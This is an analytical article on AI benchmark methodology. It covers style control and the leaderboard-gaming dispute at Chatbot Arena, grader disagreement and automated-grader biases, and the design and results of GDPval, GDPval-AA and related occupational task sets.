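Statisticians can estimate how much a style feature affects votes and subtract it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model, along with counts of headings, bold text and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + γz)/400))

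z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The effect of length, γ, is estimated together with the ratings. The difference in length is divided by the total length, so 20 extra tokens matter a lot when the other answer has 20 tokens and hardly at all when it has 500.

For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points. A's answers always have 600 tokens and B's have 400, so z is 0.2. If votes across all the models give a γ of 200, length accounts for 40 of the 70 points. A's style-controlled lead is then 30 points, so we would expect A to win about 54% of the time if the answers were equally long.

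Length had by far the largest effect of the features Li and colleagues tried. With all the controls applied, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the same kind of control moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

However, controlling for style can also remove real differences in quality from the scores. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers that are also more often correct, and the regression can't separate the appeal of length from the appeal of correctness. Randomly giving users short or long versions of the same answer would be a better test of the effect of length. Whether to control for style also depends on what the ranking is meant to show. A friendly tone and clear layout may matter in choosing a chatbot for the public, but they probably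 don't in judging which model is better at law.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Arena's ratings became important enough for developers to compete over them. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from its public release. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The customised model was also among those that dropped when Arena controlled for tone and emojis.

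Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was much wider. They analysed 2 million comparisons covering 243 models and found that some developers were testing many unreleased versions privately and publishing only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the main site shortly before the Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. The team discloses that several of its members work for Cohere, whose models are also on the leaderboard.

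Picking the best of many versions can raise a rating in two ways, the first of which is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. That is correct, but a developer that publishes the higher score still benefits from the noise.

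The two sides disagreed about the size of the benefit. In the main text, Singh and colleagues say that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points in a simulation, though a summary box in the same paper gives a gain of 100 points from only 10 versions. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The rough formula above gives a result closer to Arena's. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. This advantage also shrinks as new votes come in.

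A developer can also raise its score by finding a version that Arena's voters really do like more. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. Fresh votes would not remove a real difference of this kind. Arena sees this kind of selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is fair if voters' tastes are a good guide to what customers need, but less so if the chosen version wins by being chattier.

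Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, and criticized the paper for counting only 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The paper's current version gives 8.9% for fully open-source models, and including open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

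The data is valuable because a developer can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an automated grader, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. The result is still good evidence that the data helps with Arena-style questions, but the gains on other tasks were limited.

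Arena has since fixed some of these problems. It improved its method of reweighting votes in July 2025. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it collects enough votes after the model's release, which removes most of the effect of luck on the score. It also publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 had quietly stopped appearing while only 47 were officially listed as retired. But Arena's April 2026 policy still lets developers test several versions privately, withdraw them, and receive the conversation data. Scale AI, by contrast, promises not to give outsiders the preference data behind its rankings.

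### How disagreement between graders shrinks a lead

Even careful graders disagree, which pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose that one answer in each pair is truly better, that there are no ties, and that each grader independently picks the better answer with probability q. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If they agree 71% of the time, roughly the figure for GDPval's experts when ties count as half, then q is (1 + √0.42)/2, or about 82%. Now take a model whose work is truly better in 90% of cases. It wins a single judgement when its work is better and the grader is right, or when its work is worse and the grader is wrong:

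0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18 ≈ 0.76

Noise in the preferences makes a true win rate of 90% show up as about 76%, which shrinks a lead of 382 points on the rating scale to about 200. No model could score above 82%, even if its work were better every time. The ranking stays the same because the noise shrinks every lead by the same rule, but the measured leads are too small.

Taking a majority vote of three independent graders raises accuracy to about 92%, and the same model then wins 83% of comparisons.

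The calculation also assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge. Suppose the better answer is obvious in 42% of pairs and graders guess at random on the rest. They still agree 71% of the time, but each is right in only 71% of cases, and a model whose answers are truly better in 90% of pairs wins only 67% of them. If graders share a bias, such as liking long answers, they will agree more often without being more accurate, so the 82% accuracy estimate is better seen as optimistic. And where people want different things, as the age groups did, there may be no "truly better" answer to identify.

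### Automated graders

An automated grader is a model that compares two answers. The tester typically gives it the request, both answers and some instructions, and asks it to pick the better answer or call a tie. Because the order of the answers can affect the verdict, careful testers run each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows why the swap is necessary. Graders from four families of open-weight models made 9,312 judgements of each other's answers. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict for 55.4% of pairs, and for 78.8% when Google's Gemma 2 was the grader. Random verdicts would reverse for only half the pairs, so the graders must have been following position to some extent. These are older models, and current frontier models may well be more consistent,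 but a tester should check.

**Favouring the same model family.** A grader may also prefer answers from its own family of models. This bias is hard to measure because those answers may actually be better. Awuni and colleagues first compared each grader's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi looked unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's were the weakest.

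They then tested whether each family's answers did better with its own grader than with the other three. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from Qwen and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% and 42.1%, a gain of 7.6 points for both. Across all four families, the gain ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7, and the effect remained after adding human judgements of quality. Near a 50% win rate, 6.7 points is worth about 47 rating points, three times the spread of Arena's top ten. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since each family's text was easier for its own grader to predict.

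Other studies find the same tendency in some commercial models, but not in every grader. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude graders favoured their own families and that Llama and Mistral graders did not. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested graders that handle images, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own output unusually high scores, while GPT-4o showed little bias. *UDA* (2025) found that some graders scored their own answers lower than other graders did. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction and have to measure each grader's bias.

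Evaluators usually check an automated grader by having people judge a sample and reporting how often the grader agrees with them. That rate can be compared with how often people agree with each other. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, close to the 70.8% agreement between experts, but it was built on GPT-5 and agreed less with the experts when grading strong OpenAI models.

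A grader's average agreement with people can hide a large bias. Suppose people compare models A and B 1,000 times and prefer each one 500 times. Two automated graders each agree with them on 80% of the pairs. The first makes 100 mistakes in favour of each model, so A's win rate is still 50%. The second makes all 200 of its mistakes in favour of A, so A wins 70% and gains a false lead of 147 Elo points. Only the first grader is usable for this comparison, even though both have the same agreement rate.

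Testers should therefore report disagreements separately for each model and in each direction. They can also use graders from several developers, but the choice of panel affects the results. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, switching from a balanced panel to a different one changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes. Reporting disagreements by model and direction would also be useful for tests that mark against written criteria, such as HealthBench Professional, where OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade both its own models and Claude. To judge whether the scores favour GPT-6 Astra, readers would need to know how often doctors disagreed with the grader about each developer's answers.

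## GDPval, a task set built from 44 occupations

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models do the work of particular occupations. People from each occupation wrote and completed the tasks, and others from the same occupation compared the human deliverables with the models'. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), because OpenAI used US economic figures to choose the occupations.

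### Choosing the occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. In each sector they took the five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total pay, meaning the combined wages of everyone in the occupation. Because they ranked occupations only within each sector, OpenAI's list includes concierges and rental clerks (from real estate) alongside lawyers and financial managers. Retail trade has only four occupations on the list, so the total is 44 rather than 45. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

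The team identified digital occupations using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4o labelled every task as digital or not. The team then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. For example, an occupation with four tasks weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 would qualify even if only the first two were digital, because those two make up 70% of the total weight.

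The "digital" label is broad enough to include registered nurses and supervisors of police officers. OpenAI's announcement describes the same step as separating knowledge work from physical work. But some non-physical work, such as reassuring a patient, doesn't produce a file that a grader can look at, so GDPval can test only part of a nurse's job, such as writing care plans and records. The team checked its labels against an established classification of work from labour economics and found that occupations with more digital tasks also had more non-routine mental work and less manual work. This supports the labels on average but doesn't show whether they are right for occupations like nursing.

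### Writing and reviewing the tasks

Task writers needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and averaged 14. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and about one applicant in ten was successful. Most lived in the United States, Britain or Canada.

Each task consists of a request and a deliverable based on the task writer's professional work. About two thirds of the tasks also have reference files, such as a spreadsheet to analyse. Writers replaced confidential details with invented ones.

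An OpenAI model first screened each task for possible problems, such as missing files or work that looked like it would take only five minutes. A general reviewer then checked that the task followed the project's rules. Next, someone from the occupation judged whether the task was typical of the work and whether a colleague could do it with the information supplied. Finally, another expert sent the task back to its writer for revision until it was good enough. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average.

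The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and its reported win rates come from these 220 tasks.

Experts rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well they represented the occupation. This is encouraging, although most of the reviewers came from the same pool as the writers. Screening out short tasks makes the set less typical of some jobs. Every public task takes at least half an hour, while an order clerk or customer service representative may spend most of the day on requests that take a few minutes each.

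GDPval's task writers matched their tasks to O*NET, and Patwardhan and colleagues say the set covers the majority of O*NET's work activities. This is true of the broad categories, where the public tasks cover 26 of 41, but they cover only 208 of the 1,470 specific O*NET tasks in the team's count, or 14%.

The paper's main text gives the average task length as seven hours, but its appendix gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the public tasks and 8.6 for the full set. The seven-hour figure fits the 404 minutes that the team used to estimate time and cost savings. Neither the first version nor the one for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, explains the difference, and the text is the same in both. One task in the full set takes 605 hours, or about 15 working weeks, and adds almost half an hour to the mean by itself. The median is therefore a better guide, at five hours for the public tasks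 and four for the full set.

### One task from request to grade

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* includes the full text of a public task for audio and video technicians. The task is to make a stage plot, a one-page diagram that shows each venue on a tour how to set up the band's equipment.

The band has five members. Two singers use in-ear monitors but also want floor monitors, called wedges, in front of them. The drummer sings without an in-ear monitor and needs a wedge at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The stage plot must be a landscape PDF with icons for all the equipment, the front of the stage at the bottom, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

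"Stage right" means the performers' right as they face the audience, so the bass player belongs on the left of the page. The request also requires the wedges to be numbered counterclockwise from stage right, which gives the order bass, first singer, second singer, guitar, drums. Reversing the band is an easy mistake, and the plot could look just as professional, but a crew that followed it would put everything on the wrong side.

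The technician who wrote the request also supplies a stage plot, which serves as the human baseline. Another technician then ranks the unlabelled plots, and the ranking takes over an hour on average.

For the first results, each model attempted each task three times and three people judged each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per task. If graders preferred a model's stage plot in two comparisons, called one a tie and preferred the human's plot in the other six, the model would have won or tied three out of nine, or 33%. The overall score is the average across all 220 tasks.

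GDPval reports 71% agreement between experts and 66% between the automated grader and experts. It scores each verdict 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie. A half-point difference between two graders counts as 50% agreement, and opposite choices count as 0%.

The five-point difference is limited evidence that the automated grader is nearly as good as an expert, because including weak models raises both agreement rates. GPT-4o won only about one comparison in eight, so a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with the experts on well over 80% of GPT-4o's deliverables. Agreement was highest for the weaker models. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts, and the automated grader couldn't reliably mark 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required internet access or software in languages other than Python.

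### The first results

Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the seven models in the first test, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons with the experts. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models had matched or beaten the experts in "just over half" of the tasks, but 47.6% is less than half. The ICLR version and OpenAI's announcement both have "just under half".

With 220 tasks, the standard error is at most 3.4 points, so the 95% interval for Opus 4.1 runs from about 41% to 54%. The model may do slightly worse than the professionals or slightly better.

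Claude did best on files such as PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where layout matters, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. To find out why models lost, the team had a model sort the graders' written explanations into categories. The most common problem was failure to follow the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested deliverable in 7.8% of its samples and Grok 4 in 6.0%, compared with 1.8% for Claude and 1.4% for GPT-5. Factual errors came up in only 2% to 3% of samples for every model, but graders may have missed some, since a missing file is easier to notice than a wrong figure in a table.

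The models didn't all run in the same harness. OpenAI gave its own models web search and a tool for running code, and tested Claude, Gemini and Grok through their developers' apps. It used the apps to get the best performance from each competitor, and Claude's had a new feature for creating files. But an app that handled files badly would have lowered its model's score, so some of the missing deliverables may reflect the app rather than the model.

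### What the further experiments found

GDPval's requests normally contain everything needed to do the task. In one experiment, the team cut them to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where to find a number in the reference files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. People often have to do this at work, so the standard scores probably overstate how well a model would handle a brief request from a colleague. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates can't be compared with the main ones.

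A loss shows only that a grader preferred the human's work, so the team asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and about 26% were "bad", meaning the work was unfit for use. In about 48% of cases, the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. In the other 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

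GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the ratings apply evenly, about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and just under 2% were catastrophic. So a model can lose most of its comparisons and still usually produce usable work, but one catastrophic deliverable in about 55 is a lot for a hospital or a law firm.

Adding the reversed verdicts to GPT-5's score would be a mistake, because the team asked for second opinions only on losses. Reversing 23% of its losses would raise its win rate from 39% to 53%, but other experts would presumably have overturned some of the wins too. If they had also reversed 23% of the wins, GPT-5's win rate would have been about 44%.

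**Prompts and tools.** GPT-5 lost many comparisons because of obvious formatting faults. More than half of its PDFs contained black squares where a character failed to display. The team wrote a general prompt telling the model to avoid an unusual type of hyphen, and to convert every page to an image and check it before submitting. They also let the model fetch web pages, had it produce four versions, and used GPT-5 to pick the best.

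The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five points. More reasoning effort added up to 6.1 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for the older o3. A developer can therefore gain about five points without a new model, so a small rise may come from the harness rather than the model. The black squares may also have weakened the blinding, because a grader who had seen them a few times could guess which files came from a model.

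**Task length.** Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. A model's overall score therefore depends partly on the mix of task lengths, and it probably overstates how well the model would do for someone who works mainly on long projects.

### Results for a single occupation

Patwardhan and colleagues also broke the win rates down by sector and occupation. These are the figures that an employer of accountants or nurses would most like to have, but each occupation has only five public tasks. If the true win rate is 50% and all nine comparisons on a task tend to go the same way, the standard error is:

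√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.22, or 22 points

This is the upper limit for the standard error. The lower limit is about 7.5 points, which would apply if the model's results didn't depend on the task, so that the 45 comparisons acted like 45 separate tasks. The real figure is between the two, and probably well above 7.5 points, because a model that misreads a request is likely to lose most of the comparisons on it.

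Suppose a model scores 60% for accountants and 40% for lawyers. The standard error of that 20-point gap could be as high as 32 points, so the gap is little evidence that the model is better at accounting. Even if OpenAI graded all 30 tasks in an occupation, the standard error of the occupation's score could still be 9 points. The score for a sector with 25 public tasks has a standard error of up to 10 points. GDPval can give a fair picture of performance across its 44 occupations, but a claim about any one of them needs more tasks.

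### Scores since 2025

The results below all compare models with professionals and count ties in the model's favour. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range* gives the figure for GPT-4o. The figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 come from the website Aigazine. At ICLR, Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74%, which matches the score for GPT-5.2 Pro. The score for GPT-5.4 is less certain because it comes from AI Prompt Packs, a much weaker source.

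| Model | Released | Wins and ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Spring 2024 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | Summer 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Summer 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83% |

In the original paper, the scores of OpenAI's models rose roughly linearly, by 25 points in about 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. At that rate, a model released in December 2025 would have scored about 45%, but GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 70.9%.

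A change of harness or reasoning effort could explain a few points of that jump, but not 32. Training towards the test is harder to rule out. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval scores would improve, and they did. Since September 2025, anyone has also been able to download the public tasks. Such training may have made the models better at office work in general, but GDPval can't show how much of the gain carries over to other work.

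Win rates against professionals also become less informative as they approach 100%, and disagreement among graders lowers the score at which this happens. At the experts' rate of agreement, even a model whose work was always better might win only about 82% of comparisons. Counting ties would raise that a little, but a score of 83% leaves little room to measure improvement in later models.

Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They argued that GDPval has no upper limit, because testers can replace the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. By the summer of 2026, developers were reporting results from a version of the test that compares models with each other. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published that July, lists GDPval-AA v2 ratings of 1,747.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,759.6 for Claude Fable 5, but no win rate against professionals.

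### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis built GDPval-AA from OpenAI's 220 public tasks. The requests and reference files are essentially the same, but almost everything else is different, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains:

| | GDPval, first results | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | OpenAI's tools for its own models, developers' apps for the rest | Stirrup, Artificial Analysis' own harness, for every model |
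| Attempts per task | Three | One |
| Opponent | A professional's deliverable | Another model's deliverable |
| Grader | People from the occupation | One of three frontier models |
| Result | Share of wins and ties | Rating, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600 |

Stirrup gives each model a computer and up to six tools, for searching the web, opening pages, running commands, viewing images, submitting files and giving up on the task. Running every model in the same harness removes the unfairness of comparing them in different developers' apps and tools, although a model may do better in the harness its developer designed for it.

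GDPval-AA is also much cheaper to run than a test with human experts, so Artificial Analysis can add new models soon after their release. But nobody from the occupation looks at the results. In the stage plot example, one model would compare two other models' diagrams, and if it misidentified which side was "stage right", it might well pick the one with the band reversed.

The ratings also depend on where Artificial Analysis fixes the scale, and it has changed this several times. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 led Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for the first version with a rating of 1,667. The newer GPT-5.5 is rated 1,493.7 in OpenAI's July table, which uses the second version. The two ratings are on different scales, so the lower number doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is worse.

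According to *GDPval-AA v2*, a secondary source from systems-analysis.ru, the second version, introduced in June 2026, placed the professionals' deliverables at about 1000 on its scale and replaced a single model grader with a panel of three. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it sampled comparisons and re-anchored the scale again. Version 2.1 then fixed the scale to DeepSeek's model.

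Win rates over professionals calculated from these ratings are estimates, not measured results. When professionals were fixed at 1000, the usual rating formula implied that GPT-5.6 Sol, at 1,747.8, would win 98.7% of comparisons with a professional, and that GPT-5.5, at 1,493.7, would win 94.5%. But the models earned those ratings mostly by beating other models, with models as the graders, and a model grader may give more weight to a neat layout than an accountant would. The formula also assumes that a model is equally strong against every opponent. In version 2.1, the fixed point is another model, so ratings are no longer tied to professionals at 1000.

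Version 2.1 also accounts for grader mistakes. It estimates how reliable the graders are from past comparisons and uses that estimate when fitting the ratings. A rating gap therefore predicts how often the higher-rated model would win if the grader made no mistakes. A model with a 200-point lead should win 76% of comparisons under such a grader, but only about 68% under one that is right 85% of the time.

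The ratings are still useful for comparing models. These are some of the entries on the leaderboard in late November 2026:

| Configuration | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1830 | ±27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1767 | ±18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Xhigh) | 1753 | ±24 |
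| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1733 | ±24 |

The top four ratings are within 36 points of each other, and the difference between any two has a margin of error of about 37 points, so their order could be due to chance. Reasoning effort has a larger effect. Fable 5.2 gains 77 points between "Xhigh" and "Max", which is more than its deficit to the leader. At "Xhigh" it ranks below its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at "Max". A table that listed only "Claude Fable 5.2", without the effort setting, could make the new model look either better or worse than the old one.

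No OpenAI model is in the top 15, although GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from that index in version 5.0 and now publishes it separately.

### Are the tasks out of date?

In November 2026, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, called GDPval "woefully inadequate" for evaluating current frontier models. They argued that OpenAI designed the tasks before AI agents were in common use, and that it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models earn back their cost, and think a benchmark should concentrate on those fields. Their own benchmark, GDPx, therefore leaves out government, real estate and insurance. They have an obvious interest in replacing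 GDPval, but they concede that it and its derivatives are still the most popular general-purpose benchmarks in model release tables.

OpenAI acknowledged much of the first objection at the outset, and Patwardhan and colleagues listed the limits in their paper. Each task is precisely specified, and the model gets one attempt, so it can't ask a client questions or submit a second draft. The researchers excluded work that needs a company's own software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach, whereas a GDPval task starts after that decision, with a request for the brief.

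These omissions matter more in 2026 than they did in 2025. The best model in 2025 lost more than half of its comparisons, which showed that models were not yet as good as professionals even at well-defined tasks. Now that the best model scores 83%, the open question is whether models can handle the parts of the job that GDPval leaves out. Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks with newer agent software, so its results don't cover those parts either.

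GDPval is still a reasonable test of whether a cheaper model is good enough for routine documents, but a poor one for choosing between the most capable models for a long project. The professionals' ratings suggest that its tasks resemble real work, and a task doesn't become less typical of a job when models learn to do it. The GDPval-AA ratings also still separate many of the models, though not the top few.

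The second objection, about sampling, concerns the benchmark's purpose. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. If so, an investor who wants to know where the next model will earn money should concentrate on fields where greater capability is worth paying for. A labour ministry, however, wants to know what could happen to clerks, nurses and property managers, and it would learn almost nothing about them from a benchmark limited to chip design and quantitative trading.

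GDPval doesn't fully represent the economy because every occupation has the same number of tasks, and so the same influence on the score, whatever its share of wages. Suppose a model wins 90% of comparisons in an occupation with $10 billion in annual wages and 40% in one with $300 billion. The simple average is 65%, but weighting by wages gives about 42%. A GDPval win rate therefore doesn't measure the share of GDP, or even of these occupations' wages, that a model could earn.

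The main argument for GDPval's design is that a test of what models can do could give earlier warning of AI's economic effects than statistics on AI use and economic growth. Those statistics appear only after companies have adopted a technology, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that adoption took decades for electricity and computers.

In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), two researchers made a first check of this idea by comparing, for each department, GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval with the growth in business customers' use of frontier models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. The researchers concluded that benchmarks may help forecast usage but don't account for everything that influences it.

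Even that may be too strong, because a correlation of 0.34 means that the benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With only 19 departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. But noisy measurements tend to weaken a correlation, so the true link could be stronger if each department's GDPval gain was measured on only a few tasks. Even a close link would show only that people sent the model more requests, not that they could use its output.

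## Other occupational task sets, their scoring rules and human baselines

The same model can score very differently on different tests of office work. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 68.6% of the banking, consulting and legal tasks described in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), but passed only 9.6% of the tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026). It scored 7.9% on MBABench 2.0, where the tasks are to build financial models in spreadsheets, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page. These tests overlap in subject with GDPval, but their designers made different choices about which work to sample, how much information to supply with each task, and how to mark the result.

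Several of the publishers have a commercial interest in the results. Mercor (which runs APEX-Agents), Surge AI and Snorkel AI sell expert-made data or testing to AI developers, and a test that models fail helps advertise those services. SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI industry and built its benchmark, GDPx, with 14 specialised data suppliers. These interests are a reason to look closely at how each company picked its tasks, but they don't make the scores wrong, and outsiders can download many of the tasks and check them.

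### Which work the tasks come from

GDPval draws its tasks from the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a project led from UC Berkeley with funding from Snorkel AI, is intended to cover every kind of non-physical industry, whatever its economic weight. It divides this work into 55 subfields based on the US government's classification of occupations. Experts supplied 960 workflows from projects they had already completed. These provide 1,490 tasks, because the same workflow can be used with different inputs. For example, 18 tasks involve programming a cutting machine, each for a different part.

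The public portion is much smaller. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports 122 public tasks in the current version, 19 of them in business and finance and only two in law. These tasks can give a broad picture, but a law firm would learn almost nothing from them about legal work. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with a pass rate of 47.5%, one task ahead of Qwen 4 in third place.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Scale AI says it chose freelance work because each project is self-contained, with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects total over 6,000 hours and $140,000, which is a little over $20 an hour. Much of the sample is work such as 3D models, animation and architectural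 drawings, which few office workers produce.

Human graders compare the model's deliverable for each RLI project with the professional's, and the model succeeds if they judge its work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50, because Fable's tokens cost more. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

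In July 2026, 凤凰网 reported 16.1% for Fable 5 rather than 15.8%, because US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The 15.8% figure corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, so the testers presumably finished the rest.

APEX-Agents covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, so its results don't show how well a model would do in other occupations. The original had 480 tasks, according to *ShellBench* (2026), and version 1.1 keeps 80 for each profession. With 80 tasks, the standard error of a score for one profession is at most 5.6 points, compared with at most 22 for the five public tasks that GDPval has per occupation. APEX-Agents is therefore a much better guide than GDPval for a bank or a law firm.

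GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields where Kan and colleagues expect the most capable models to be worth their price, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. When it launched in November 2026, the best model scored 12%. Nearly every model scored exactly 0 in finance and law, although two months earlier Fable 5.1 had solved more than two thirds of the banking, consulting and legal tasks in APEX-Agents. The scores differ because the GDPx tasks are much harder. A test's designers can set the general level of its scores by choosing harder or easier tasks.

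| Task set | Work sampled | Size | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 55 non-physical subfields | 122 public tasks | 47.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 240 projects | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Banking, consulting, corporate law | 240 tasks | 68.6% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |
| GDPx | 11 high-value fields | 206 tasks | 12% (November 2026) |
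| DAYJOB: Tax | Eight areas of tax practice | 50 assignments | 10.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, October 2026) |

### How much the model has to find out

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026), Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI reviewed GDPval, RLI and the original APEX-Agents. They expected progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But they found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that a model could do a whole job. In some newer sets, the model must find more of the necessary information itself.

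APEX-Agents 1.1 puts some of the information needed for a task in emails, spreadsheets and other documents. A task might require a valuation without giving the method, while an old message shows which method the firm prefers. The instructions tell the model that such information may be in the files. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Kimi K3's success rate on the same tasks was 29.7 points higher when it searched than when it didn't. Bennett and colleagues conclude that failing to search lowered these models' scores. A developer might fix that with better instructions or training in when to search, without making the model better at finance.

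DAYJOB: Tax has 50 assignments with 1,789 files, a median of 30 each, including tax returns, bank records and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. In one assignment, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama. Its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, so it may owe tax in the other four, but the model is not told to check this.

Another assignment concerns Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date would allow her to exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax, because she would have lived there for at least two of the previous five years. She would lose that right around the end of August 2027. Claude Opus 5.5 warned her about the deadline in all five attempts, and Astra never did. Surge AI argues that a tax adviser should raise such a point even if the client doesn't ask. Most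 clients would probably agree, but Astra correctly answered Anna's question about the two dates. The people who wrote the criteria had to judge how heavily to penalize the omission.

Some tasks also require the model to decide which information to ignore. AutomationBench, the source of one line in OpenAI's table, has 600 public business workflows in 47 simulated applications. According to *ShellBench*, AutomationBench's designers planted misleading records and company rules among the data. A model could carry out every step competently and still fail because it trusted the wrong record.

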